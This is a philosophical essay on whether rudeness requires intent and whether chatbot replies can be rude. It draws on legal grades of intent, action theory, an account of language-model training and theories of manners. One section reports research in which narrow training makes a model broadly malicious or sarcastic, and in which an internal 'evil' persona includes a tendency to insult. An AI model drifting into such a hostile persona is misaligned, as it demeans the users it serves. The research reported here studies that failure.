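# Whether rudeness requires intent, and whether software-generated text can have any

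## The question, the kinds of intent, and how a language model writes

Rudeness is conduct that offends or disrespects people and usually breaks a convention about how to treat others. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a person can be rude without intending to be. The disagreement now also bears on chatbots, programs in everyday use that converse in ordinary prose. Users sometimes call a chatbot's reply rude, and other people answer that software cannot be rude because it means nothing by what it prints. That answer assumes both that rudeness requires intent and that no intent lies behind anything a chatbot prints, but a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

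Suppose someone circulates a draft proposal and gets the reply "You clearly haven't thought about this". It could come from a colleague who resents the author and wants to hurt them, from a friend who is blunt with everybody, hopes the proposal succeeds, and wants to prompt a second look quickly, or from a chatbot the author asked for comments on the draft. The words and their meaning in English are the same in all three cases. The colleague and the friend were clearly trying to do different things, but it is much less clear that the chatbot was trying to do anything.

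From the outside, though, even the colleague and the friend look alike. Nobody has direct access to another person's thoughts, as the impoliteness research pages at Lancaster University point out, so people infer an intention to offend from indirect evidence, such as a history of sniping or a copy sent to the boss. Courts have the same difficulty. The judge in one English murder trial told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to go by what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the judge to contrast people with software, which engineers can open up and inspect. Engineers can read every number in a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, but its inner workings remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

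### Intent and intentionality

Intent is aiming at something or planning to bring it about. Intentionality, in philosophy, is the capacity of a thought, sentence or picture to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* connects the word with the Latin *tendere* and the image of a mind as a bow that can point its arrows at different targets, and warns against confusing intentionality with intention. A belief that the proposal is thin and a fear that it will fail both have intentionality, because they are about the proposal, but neither is an intention. Intending is one of many mental states that have this aboutness, and it differs from the others in the part it plays in producing action.

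Philosophers argue over whether a chatbot's sentences are about anything, but an answer would not settle whether there is intent behind them, because a sentence can be about its reader without anyone aiming to hurt the reader. The two questions are easy to confuse because philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a word that linguists who study impoliteness often use to mean intent. Lancaster University's page *Intentionality*, for instance, is about whether people mean to be impolite.

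### From aiming to accident

Criminal lawyers have carefully sorted the relevant states of mind, because punishment depends on them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that many American states have adapted, lists four, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Pure accident ranks below all four. The Code's thresholds are too strict for an unkind email, but the same order applies to rudeness.

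| Kind | The writer's state of mind | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming to offend (purpose) | Offending the recipient is the writer's conscious object. | The colleague sends the sentence to make the author feel small. |
| Knowing that one will offend (knowledge) | The writer wants something else and is practically certain that offence will come with it. | An editor with forty drafts to clear sends it to save time, sure that this author will be hurt. |
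| Running the risk (recklessness) | The writer sees a serious risk of offence and goes ahead without good reason. | A reviewer suspects that the author is touchy, shrugs and sends it anyway. |
| Failing to foresee (negligence) | The writer does not think of offence, though a reasonable person would have. | The friend forgets that the author gave up a year of weekends to the draft. |
| Accident | The writer did not foresee the offence and had no reason to. | A remark about a crossword reaches the author through a fault in the mail system. |

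Only purpose is intent in the strict sense, and the Code treats "with intent" and "purposely" as equivalent. Ashton also counts knowledge as intent, which English lawyers call oblique intent, and notes that terms such as recklessness mean different things in different countries.

A person can aim at a result without enjoying it. Ashton's example is a dental patient, who does not want the pain and whose aim is to be free of toothache later. By contrast, when a result serves as a means, the law treats the person as having aimed at it. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By that reasoning, a manager who humiliates a trainee to make him work harder intends the humiliation, even if he sincerely wishes a kinder method had worked. The aim also does not have to be likely to succeed. An assassin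 who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and a colleague who doubts that his jibe will register still intends to offend.

Knowledge, as a kind of intent, covers side effects that a person foresees as almost certain but does not aim at. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die. English courts have accepted this knowledge as sufficient for murder in some cases. Ashton makes an exception for someone whose purpose is to avoid that kind of result, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure the child and that the fire would kill. A friend who knows that the remark will hurt, but sends it to spare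 the author a worse humiliation at next week's meeting, is in a similar position.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what was actually in the person's mind, while negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Lancaster University's pages describe a woman who met a friend after a long gap and was told that she had more "curves" than she used to. She took it as a huge insult and rated the offence very high, but she rated his intent low and wrote that he was not malicious. The suggested explanation is that she thought he should, as a friend, have foreseen the offence. The sociologist Erving Goffman used a coarser division into intended insults, offences that are by-products of something else, and unwitting offences. *Impoliteness and hate speech* (Culpeper, 2021) treats Goffman's division as a touchstone for the linguistics of the subject.

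Software fits this scale awkwardly. Ashton observes that some learning programs never predict the results of their actions, and it is hard to see how such a program could know of a risk or disregard one. Negligence seems to fit better because it doesn't require awareness, and Ashton raises the possibility of a "reasonable algorithm" as a counterpart to the law's reasonable person. But "should have been aware" is a more natural complaint about the people who built or deployed a program than about the program itself, which may be incapable of awareness.

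### What it takes to intend something

The legal scale grades intent but doesn't explain what intending is. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where an answer gives the agent's reason for acting. If someone knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump, the question doesn't apply in that sense, because the face caused the movement but was not his reason for it. The question also doesn't apply when the agent can say, "I was not aware I was doing that." It does apply when the answer is "for no particular reason", so an idle act can still be intentional.

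One act has many descriptions, and a person may know they are doing it under some of them but not others. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints a passage in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, although both describe the same act. Similarly, the friend who sent the email could explain why he commented on the draft, but if asked why he humiliated its author, he would say he had no idea he was doing so. His single sentence was intentional as a comment but not as a humiliation.

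The hard case is the editor who knows that the remark will hurt and does not care. Anscombe imagines a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range that marks an action as intentional, so the man does not intentionally poison the household. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes much the same man but concludes that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. The editor is therefore either not intentionally rude or intentionally rude without intending the rudeness, and much of the disagreement about whether rudeness "needs intent" may come down to this choice of words.

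In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls Anscombe's approach strikingly social because it begins with a question that one person can put to another. The approach applies awkwardly to chatbots. Anyone can type "Why did you write that?" and get an answer in the form of a reason, but that reason may have played no part in producing the earlier sentence. Anscombe had already asked whether a person intends something just because they say they do.

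Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts instead with intentions about the future. "We are planning creatures," Bratman writes, and intentions are typically parts of plans that coordinate what a person does over time and with others. Intentions differ from desires in this way. A person can sensibly want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but intending both would be irrational because they cannot fit into one workable plan. An intention also involves commitment, so the person tends to keep it without reconsidering and works out how to carry it out. The spiteful colleague fits this account well if he has settled on making his rival look foolish before Thursday. He chooses the wording, decides whom to copy in, and drops any idea of asking the rival a favour on Wednesday.

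A retort in a flash of temper fits the view of intentions as plans less well, since nobody planned it. The Stanford entry raises a general form of this objection, asking why every intentional act must involve a plan. Bratman argues that doing something intentionally requires intending something, though not necessarily that very thing. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, that are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. A player who hits one target does so intentionally. But a rational player who knows about the link cannot have intended to hit both, and nothing distinguished the two attempts before the hit, so the player intended to hit neither target in particular. Similarly, a writer might insult someone intentionally while intending only to win the argument.

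Wanting to hurt someone is also different from wanting to communicate something. The colleague and the friend both want the author to recognise what they think of the draft, which is a communicative intention (the philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on such intentions), but only the colleague wants the author to suffer. Someone may also want to hurt without communicating, such as a colleague who quietly leaves a person's name off the slides and hopes nobody detects a message. Culpeper reports a proposal by the legal scholar Walters that applies this distinction to hate crime. Under the proposal, the offender must intend to express the insult but need only be aware that it will probably demean the victim. The two intentions therefore need separate evidence in a chatbot, because finding an intention to communicate would not establish an intention to offend.

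### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes its basic operation in some detail.

1. The software turns the conversation so far into tokens, and each token into a long list of numbers.
2. These lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer a mechanism called attention adjusts the numbers for one token in the light of the others before it, so that the numbers for "sat" come to reflect that a cat did the sitting.
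3. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" gets a high one and "aardvark" a low one.
4. The software picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

Suppose that a reply has reached "You clearly haven't" and that the model gives "thought" 40 per cent, "read" 15 per cent and "considered" 10 per cent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. (The figures are invented.) Software that always took the likeliest token would print "thought" every time. With a weighted draw, "thought" comes up in two runs out of five. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

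P(reply | conversation) = P(t₁ | conversation) × P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | conversation, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply in order. There is no separate step at which the software selects a finished sentence.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model text, often trillions of words, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next token better. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, taken from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the model comes to assign a higher probability to "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". The result is a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". A base model continues the text it is given, whether that is a recipe or a forum quarrel.

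Post-training turns the base model into something that answers questions. Developers first train it on sample requests with good responses, which teaches it the form of a conversation. Then people or other models compare or rate its answers. In the older method, developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict these ratings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) also describes direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a computer checks as correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on these methods, reports that training for reasoning and agent work often skips the preference stage.

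The ratings apply to text. *Who Put the I in AI?* stresses that nobody at this stage inspects the model's internal states, so a courteous answer is rewarded whether or not anything like goodwill lies behind it. *What Broke & Why* emphasizes that the method can only strengthen or weaken answers the model already produces some of the time. Ratings can make an insult improbable without removing the model's ability to produce one.

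When someone uses the chatbot, the model's input contains more than the user's question. The company that runs the service usually puts instructions at the top, perhaps "be concise and frank", and the conversation follows as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, with the assistant's next turn left blank for the model to fill. Many current systems also generate reasoning text, a "chain of thought", before the visible answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the result is best understood as a character. Pre-training on novels, news and forums teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The plain-language version, *persona selection model* from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes the user as talking to a character in a machine-written story. Marks and colleagues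 do not know how complete this account is.

### Where hostility could come in

Language models encounter rude text in pre-training, because people on the internet often accuse one another of not thinking. Developers filter out some harmful text beforehand, but Marks and colleagues note that predicting what comes next in a forum thread requires modelling the participants' goals and temperaments, including the unpleasant ones. Whether the model then writes unpleasantly itself depends mostly on the later steps.

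Post-training normally makes rudeness less likely, but it can accidentally have the opposite effect. When developers train a model to give wrong answers to medical questions, it may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by reasoning that a malicious or sarcastic character would give such answers, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice or sarcasm in general. They also summarise 2025 work in which Chen and others found a pattern of activity inside models that corresponds to an "evil" character. The pattern breaks down into narrower parts, one of which corresponds to insults. Training data, the operator's instructions, or examples of the trait earlier in the conversation can strengthen the pattern.

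Lu and others also found in 2025 that emotional exchanges can move a model away from its usual Assistant character. Random sampling will sometimes produce a curt opening that the model gave a low probability, and every later token then continues from it. Some services filter the finished text, which may or may not catch the result. The best explanations for the remark about the draft proposal are probably the ordinary ones, that the model was instructed to be frank or that a user asked for harsh criticism.

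None of this settles whether the chatbot intended anything. The argument that a program which only predicts tokens cannot intend commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting this argument doesn't show that chatbots have intentions, though. Goldstein and Levinstein, who take intentions to be plans for achieving goals given what the world is like, find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They judge the evidence suggestive but inconclusive on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. There is little in a one-line reply to a draft to which their theory can be applied, and rather more in the behaviour of AI agents, which pursue a task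 over many steps with software for planning and memory.

It is also unclear what would have the intention, if there is one. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as we do with a character in a story, but they hesitate to attribute beliefs and goals to the network that generates the story. A novelist can write a spiteful letter for a spiteful character without feeling spite. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views of the network. In one, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. In the other, it has no aims and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. They leave open which view is closer to the truth.

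## What makes an act rude, and whether intent is part of it

A chatbot's text might be rude even if nothing behind it intends anything, unless rudeness requires intent. Most philosophers who write about manners think people can be rude without meaning to. But they also connect rudeness with expressing disrespect, and a critic can use that connection to argue that unintended rudeness is impossible.

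### A word that describes and condemns

Philippa Foot's *Moral Arguments* (1958) uses the word "rude" to argue against Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, who held that facts alone never commit anyone to a value judgement. On their view, two people could agree on every fact about an action and still disagree about whether it was wrong, without either making a mistake. Foot chose "rude" because it clearly evaluates, but people are not free to apply it however they like.

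"Rude" is an evaluative word, which people use to express disapproval of something and discourage it. But Foot argued that it fits only behaviour that "causes offence by indicating lack of respect". Anyone who agrees that a remark does this, and who is willing to discuss manners at all, cannot then deny that the remark is rude. Foot also imagines a man who says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, although he does not believe that this offends anyone. He is no longer talking about rudeness, so his claim does not count as an eccentric opinion about it. Philosophers now call concepts like this "thick" because they are evaluative and also have substantial descriptive content. *What are Thick Concepts?* (Eklund, 2011) lists "rude" among them, with "courage" and "brutality".

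Neither Foot's description of rudeness nor her examples mention intent. In one example, a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, which is disrespectful only by convention. In the other, a man pushes someone out of the way, which is disrespectful by nature. Clouds can indicate rain without meaning anything, and keeping a hat on could indicate disrespect in the same way.

The word "indicating" is ambiguous, though. A faulty gauge can indicate an empty tank when the tank is full. If behaviour can likewise indicate disrespect that isn't there, a person could be rude without any particular state of mind. Otherwise, a rude person must really lack respect. Foot did not need to choose between these readings for her argument about facts and values, but anyone developing a theory of rudeness does.

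### Rudeness as a breach of convention

MacLachlan (2021), in *Rude Inquiry*, distinguishes three accounts of rudeness. On the one she calls the Faux Pas account, rudeness is simply the violation of a social convention. The history of the word gives this some support. "Rude" comes from the Latin *rudis*, meaning unwrought or unrefined, and "boor" comes from Dutch and German words for a peasant. The Oxford English Dictionary still lists lack of education as a sense of "rudeness" ahead of bad manners. A person who was rude in this older sense had never learned the rules, so could hardly have broken them on purpose.

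Intent makes no difference on this account. In a 1972 passage quoted in Buss's *Appearing Respectful* (1999), Foot made the related point that moral judgement considers a person's reasons as well as the deed, while law and etiquette "require only that certain things are done or left undone". This is too sweeping about law, since criminal codes grade many offences by state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) illustrates her view of etiquette with someone who flouts its rules and counts as gauche whatever their purposes.

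MacLachlan objects that the Faux Pas account "undermoralizes" rudeness because it puts using the wrong fork on a level with making a guest feel unwelcome. Foot had already noticed that some breaches of convention aren't rude. She thought it rude to wear flannels to a formal dinner but merely "not done" to wear a dinner jacket for tennis.

It is also doubtful that rudeness always breaks a convention. Buss describes someone who treats a shy stranger with all the formality the group considers proper, in order to remind the stranger that they are an outsider. This person follows every rule and is still rude. A defender of the account could reply that a more general convention forbids making newcomers feel small. That reply works less well for another of Buss's examples, the caste code that required Brahmins to humiliate people it classed as untouchable. A Brahmin who did so was following the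 conventions of his society, but Buss considers the behaviour extremely impolite as well as immoral.

### Rudeness as disrespect

MacLachlan's second group of philosophers identifies rudeness with disrespect. Buss argues that respecting people involves more than letting them pursue their own goals. She imagines a community where everyone obeys Kant's moral law and nobody obstructs anyone else's plans. A member of this community could still examine her fingernails whenever a neighbour tried to talk to her. This would be disrespectful because it would imply that the neighbour's feelings and point of view do not matter. Buss thinks polite behaviour is the only way to "say" directly to people that they have dignity. Even if people said "you are worthy of respect" when passing the salt, the phrase would just be a new form of "please".

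In *On Manners*, Stohr accepts that manners are mostly conventional but holds that they have authority because people express moral attitudes through them. MacLachlan explains that Stohr borrows a distinction from the advice columnist Judith Martin (Miss Manners) between etiquette, which consists of local rules, and manners, the principles that give those rules their authority. A traveller who takes her shoes off at the door in one country and keeps them on in another may be following the same principle of respect for her hosts. The principle can even require her to break a rule. In an apocryphal story, Queen Victoria drank from her finger bowl so that the Shah of Persia, who had just drunk from his, would not be embarrassed.

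Amy Olberding, in *The Wrongs of Rudeness*, describes manners as behaviour that symbolically demonstrates "prosocial values". Olberding draws on Confucian philosophers. MacLachlan (2020) points out in *Risks and Temptations* that Olberding puts more weight on people's dependence on one another than on respect between separate individuals. The typical rude person in Olberding's account is inattentive or thoughtless.

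None of these three philosophers requires an intention to offend, but they do seem to require some fault in the person's attitude. Buss thinks people should have a troubled conscience about a mistake in manners if they made it because they did not care how they came across. She also criticises the "code of the street" in some American cities, partly because people who live by it cannot risk excusing a slight as an accident or a sign of ignorance. Stohr defines rude behaviour as reflecting bad moral principles, or an inconsistency with good ones "that we think a person should be able to recognize". The phrase "should be able to" makes this a standard of negligence.

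Daly (2018), in *On Insults*, defines insults as "expressions of a lack of due regard" and explicitly allows for unintended offence. Daly sorts insults into eight kinds by whether they are intended, whether they are acts or omissions, and whether they cause offence. For example, if a host deliberately leaves a rival off a party's guest list and the rival never hears about the party, the host has committed an intended insult by omission that causes no offence. Leaving someone out of the article's acknowledgements could be an unintended insult, and Daly ends them by apologising for "the slight" to anyone "inadvertently left out". Daly is especially concerned with unintended insults, because understanding them better may help people avoid them.

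The word "due" matters in this definition. MacLachlan observes that people often judge rudeness only by a gut feeling that they have received less consideration than they deserve, and that people with high status in an unequal society are likely to feel this when anyone challenges it. Buss gives the extreme case of a slave owner who takes deep offence when a slave behaves as an equal. The owner's offence is real, but the slave has withheld nothing that was due. Without a similar restriction, Foot's definition would count the slave as rude.

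### The counterfactual account

Emrys Westacott's definition, from a 2011 book that defends gossip, rudeness and other bad habits, is the third account and the one MacLachlan favours. An act is rude, according to Westacott, if it meets two conditions:

- **Convention:** "it violates a social convention".
- **Concern:** "if the violation were deliberate", Westacott writes, "this would indicate a lack of concern for another person's feelings".

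Westacott adds in brackets that such a lack of concern is, in other words, "a willingness to cause someone pain".

To apply the definition, we imagine that the person committed the breach on purpose and ask what that would have shown about their concern for others. Deliberately picking up the wrong fork would show nothing about a diner's concern, unless the others at the table cared strongly about which fork was used. Deliberately arriving drunk and disruptive would show a lack of concern, so the drunk guest is rude even if he had not planned to drink so much.

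Convention still limits what can count as rude. In *Academics ‘the rudest people on earth’?*, Westacott (2013) gives the example of a conference commentator who tells a speaker that a central concept is ill-defined and a major premise false. This isn't rude, because academic conventions permit it, but a child who spoke to a parent like that in a Confucian culture would be rude. Calling a panellist's point "bullshit" is rude, though the same word may be fine between close friends. Westacott also thinks that scornful remarks about people who are not expected to hear them are signs of arrogance or snobbery but usually not rude, since they break no convention.

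The definition depends only on what a deliberate breach of convention would show, so intent to offend is almost irrelevant to whether an act is rude. People can deliberately break a convention without aiming to hurt anyone. For example, a man who knowingly talks through a concert may only want to finish his story.

The account has difficulty with deliberate acts. Suppose a guest interrupts the host to say that the dinner is about to catch fire. The guest interrupts on purpose but out of concern for the host, so by Westacott's definition the act seems not to be rude. But MacLachlan, who uses much the same example, counts emergencies as cases of justified rudeness. To count the interruption as rude, one has to judge it apart from the reason for it. Westacott's bracketed gloss causes similar trouble, because people are sometimes willing to cause pain out of concern. A friend who sends a blunt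 comment on a draft to save its author from later humiliation is willing to hurt the author but is also concerned for the author's feelings.

### The argument from expression

Despite all this, the disrespect account can be used against the idea of unintended rudeness. The argument has two premises:

1. To be rude to someone is to express disrespect for them.
2. A person expresses an attitude only by meaning to convey it.
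3. Therefore, a person who does not mean to convey disrespect is not being rude.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It would make rudeness depend on a communicative intention, though not on an intention to hurt.

Buss's account and Daly's definition both support the first premise, or something close to it. MacLachlan doubts it because she thinks contempt can be a respectful response to some people. She cites Macalester Bell's discussion of Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who answered defenders of slavery with open contempt. Bell argues that such contempt disrupts its targets' view of themselves and helps them appreciate their reasons to change. MacLachlan's more recent example is the writer Lindy West, who responded with an angry, insulting essay after a harasser created an online account in her dead father's name. The next day he emailed her an apology, writing that it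 had finally hit him that a living human being was reading his messages.

West's story shows that a rude reply can work, at least once, but not that the reply was respectful, because insults can also work by frightening or shaming people. Olberding's book has a story with the opposite moral: the comedian Sarah Silverman answered a vicious message kindly and also got an apology. The Douglass case is better evidence of respect, because Douglass offered his opponents reasons, and treating people as able to respond to reasons is a form of respect.

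Buss could reply by drawing on her discussion of a master criminal, an example suggested by the philosopher Julia Driver. The criminal repents near the end of his life and asks people to treat him with disrespect so that young men will stop admiring him. Driver thinks that people who honour the request are respecting him. Buss answers that they are respecting his wishes but not treating him with respect, and that the two sometimes conflict. By the same reasoning, Douglass could respect his opponents as people who can reason while his manner expressed disrespect. This saves the first premise, but it also means that an act can express disrespect that the person acting doesn't feel.

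The second premise is weaker. In ordinary English, a yawn expresses boredom even when the person is trying to stifle it. Olberding writes about "micromessages" that accompany what people say, and MacLachlan gives the example of an apology uttered through gritted teeth, where the speaker may be trying hard to sound sorry but still expresses something else.

People also express attitudes through conventions. Buss holds that a polite gesture can keep its symbolic meaning however insincere it is, as long as the insincerity doesn't show. This doesn't refute the premise, because a flatterer who feels no respect still means to convey it. Habit is a better counterexample. A passenger who says "thank you" to the bus driver every morning while thinking about work may not mean to convey anything on a given day, but has still thanked the driver. If people can express gratitude without meaning to, they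 can probably express disrespect that way too.

A defender of the argument could define "expressing" an attitude more strictly, as communicating it on purpose. The second premise is then true by definition, but the first becomes hard to believe. The woman examining her fingernails may not be trying to tell her neighbour anything, yet her behaviour is a standard example of rudeness. The argument appears sound only because "express" has a loose sense in the first premise and a strict one in the second.

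The defender might accept the consequence and say that she only seems rude, or that she is inconsiderate instead. Some of the linguists whose definitions Lancaster University has collected reserve "rudeness" for offence in which the hearer recognises an intention. But anyone who uses the word this way needs another word for the thoughtlessness and inattention that Olberding treats as central to the subject, and people will still call those rude when they complain about them.

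A more promising repair would be to say that a person expresses an attitude only if they have it and it shows in what they do, whether or not they mean it to. The yawn and the gritted teeth both meet this condition. The conclusion is then that rudeness requires actual disrespect, which is a version of the disrespect account and no longer a claim about intent.

### "I didn't mean to be rude"

People often say "I didn't mean to be rude". They may be denying that the act was rude, or they may be admitting that it was and asking for less blame. Only the denial would support the view that rudeness requires intent.

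Calling an act rude does not seem to imply that it was deliberate. "That was rude of me, and I didn't mean it to be" is an ordinary thing to say. But "I lied to you, but I thought it was true" is close to a contradiction, because lying involves saying what one believes to be false. "Taunt" and "snub" are more like "lie", because it is odd to say that one taunted somebody without meaning to, or snubbed them by accident.

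Someone accused of rudeness can also deny having the attitude they seemed to show. Suppose a guest asks for the salt and the cook says, "So you don't like it." A guest who answers "I didn't mean to be rude" is correcting the cook's mistaken belief that the request showed a low opinion of the food, and if the cook accepts the correction, the cook has nothing left to forgive.

Whether the remark can deny rudeness or only excuse it depends partly on the account of rudeness. If rudeness is only a breach of convention, the remark can't be a denial, since lack of intent doesn't undo the breach. On the disrespect account it can be a denial, because it may remove the evidence of disrespect, but it won't always succeed. Someone who kept looking at their phone during a friend's bad news may sincerely say that they meant nothing by it, and the friend may feel that this lack of thought was the disrespectful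 part. Westacott's definition already allows for a breach that wasn't deliberate, so on that account, as on the convention account, lack of intent is only an excuse.

These exchanges are weak evidence in any case, because manners also govern how people apologise and accept apologies. When a guest who has made a mistake says "How rude of me" and the host replies "Not at all", at least one of them is probably saying something inaccurate to be polite.

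### The accounts applied to five cases

The accounts agree that a colleague who sends an insulting email out of spite is rude. They disagree about cases where the person did not know, did not notice or could not help it, where the speaker isn't a person, and where the rudeness was justified.

| Case | Breach of convention | Disrespect | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest who has never heard of the custom walks in with shoes on. | Rude | Not rude, unless the guest should have noticed | Rude but excusable |
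| A man deep in thought forgets to greet a colleague. | Rude | Depends on why he forgot | Rude, perhaps excusable |
| A woman with Tourette's syndrome swears involuntarily at a stranger. | Rude, if a tic counts as an act | Not rude | Rude but excusable, if a tic counts as an act |
| A parrot squawks an insult that its owner taught it. | Rude, if conventions apply to parrots | Not rude, though the owner may be | Unclear |
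| Students turn their backs on a speaker in a justified protest. | Rude | Disputed | Rude but justified |

Suppose a guest from another culture wears shoes into a home where the custom is to take them off. MacLachlan sees it as an advantage of the disrespect account that it doesn't penalise people for coming from another culture. Westacott's account does call the guest rude, but MacLachlan can add that the guest's ignorance excuses it. The guest already walked in on purpose, so to imagine them being rude on purpose, we have to add that they knew about the custom and ignored it. Stohr's phrase about what a person "should be able to recognize" makes details of the scene relevant, since a neat row of shoes in the hall gives the guest a fair hint about the custom.

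Rudeness is harder to judge when people disagree about the convention itself. Burkeman, a journalist who reviewed Westacott's book, picks out its distinction between selfishly breaking a convention one accepts and not accepting it. Sons who stopped calling their fathers "Sir" presumably seemed rude at the time. Westacott thinks much apparent rudeness is of this sort and comes from living in a society whose rules are changing. Applying the definition's first condition then requires deciding whose convention counts. For shoes it is presumably the host's, but there is no such simple rule for fathers and sons.

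The argument from expression has particular trouble with the forgotten greeting, because the man did nothing to convey a message and a person can't forget something on purpose. Yet if he remembers to greet the director every morning and forgets only the cleaner, the pattern suggests that he cares less about the cleaner. Olberding observes that people are more reliably courteous to their bosses than to shop staff or housekeepers. If he forgot because his daughter was in hospital, the lapse isn't evidence of how he regards anyone. The disrespect account can distinguish these cases, while the convention account treats them alike. Daly could class the first as an unintended insult by omission, but the second is harder to classify because it isn't clear that it expresses a lack of regard.

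An involuntary tic, like the startled jump in Anscombe's example, is not an intentional action. Westacott defines rude *acts*, so the definition may not be meant to cover tics. If it does, the woman whose tic makes her swear at a stranger is rude, because swearing at a stranger would show a lack of concern if it were deliberate. MacLachlan counts unavoidable breaches as excusable, so she need not blame the woman. Even so, "excusable rudeness" seems the wrong description, and the disrespect account handles this case better. A stranger who learns about the condition has reason to withdraw the complaint altogether, whereas a colleague who learns that the man was daydreaming has reason only to forgive him.

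Nobody thinks that a parrot disrespects a visitor by repeating an insult. Its owner might, if he taught it the insult with that visitor in mind, and in that case the owner has been rude. If rudeness means breaking a convention, whether the parrot is rude depends on whether human conventions apply to birds. A parrot that walks on the dinner table isn't usually breaking the rules of etiquette, because those rules are meant for the diners.

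A deeper problem for Westacott's account is that it depends on what the breach would indicate if it were deliberate, which can be imagined in at least two ways. One is to imagine this parrot insulting the visitor on purpose, but it would then have to understand the words and know that people mind them, which would make it very different from a parrot. The other is to imagine any normal speaker saying the same words on purpose in the same room. That would clearly show a lack of concern, so the squawk would be rude. On the first approach, the account applies only to beings that could have acted deliberately, while on the second it applies to the behaviour, whatever produced it. Westacott's wording favours the first, since "the violation" means the one that actually occurred, but it does not rule out the second. The choice rarely matters for human beings, because nearly all of them can break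 a convention on purpose.

Foot set aside cases of rudeness as protest, remarking that a little rudeness is sometimes appropriate but that "rude" is still a condemning word. Westacott gives the example of people who ostentatiously ignore a lecture, which is objectionable if it expresses contempt for women scholars but may be justified if the lecturer took part in a war crime.

Philosophers who equate rudeness with disrespect have to decide whether a protest based on good moral principles can be rude. Stohr's definition refers to bad principles, so it apparently implies that such a protest isn't rude. MacLachlan objects that the students turned their backs *because* it was rude. A gesture that nobody regarded as rude would have sent a weaker message. Buss can avoid this objection because she allows that people must sometimes be rude to do the right thing, for example to save a life, when a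 more pressing duty outweighs the duty to be polite. The act is still rude, just as a broken promise is still broken when there was good reason to break it. This seems the better version of the disrespect account, although it gives up the idea that rude people always have bad principles.

### What each account requires of whoever acts

The convention account requires no state of mind. It may still require something of the agent, since a door that the wind slams in a visitor's face is not rude, although a person who slammed it would be. The simplest explanation is that conventions apply only to those who can learn them or be held to them. Someone who rejects this restriction and judges only the behaviour requires nothing of the agent, but must then call the parrot rude, and perhaps the door as well.

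The disrespect account doesn't require an intention to offend, but it does require an attitude, and so a mind that can have regard for others or fail to have it. A stone has no respect for anybody, but it isn't disrespectful, because a lack of respect counts only in someone from whom respect is due. Daly likewise speaks of "due" regard. Being thoughtless also takes the ability to think of others, and Stohr's standard, that a person should have recognised the relevant principle, makes sense only for someone who could have recognised it.

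If the imagined case must involve the same agent, Westacott's account requires that the agent be capable of acting deliberately, though not that it did so on the actual occasion. If any normal speaker can stand in for the agent, this requirement disappears and the account comes close to the convention account, with an added test for whether the breach is of a hurtful kind.

These standards give different results for small children. Buss describes small children as saying harsh things to one another, or ignoring one another, without seeming to notice anything wrong. She thinks they have not yet worked out what they and their companions are worth, and so are not full moral agents. A three-year-old who tells a visitor that she smells has broken a convention, and probably made the remark on purpose, but he may not know that the convention exists or that the remark could hurt. He has been rude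 on the convention account, though on Buss's account he is hardly able to be rude yet. On Westacott's account, the answer depends on whether a child of three could have broken that convention deliberately.

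## How people use intent when they judge rudeness

People who feel slighted usually decide quickly whether a remark was rude, without applying a philosophical definition. Their beliefs about the speaker's intent affect how bad the remark seems. But intent is only one influence, and people sometimes take serious offence even when they believe the speaker meant no harm.

### Unwitting, malicious and incidental offences

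In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) treated an offence as a threat to someone's face, the favourable image people claim for themselves when dealing with others. He sorted offences by how responsible the offender seems. After an unwitting offence, onlookers can believe that the offender would have avoided it if he had foreseen the effect, and they call it a gaffe or a faux pas. A malicious offence seems to come from spite and to be meant as an open insult. An incidental offence is a by-product, which the offender may have expected, of something he did for another reason.

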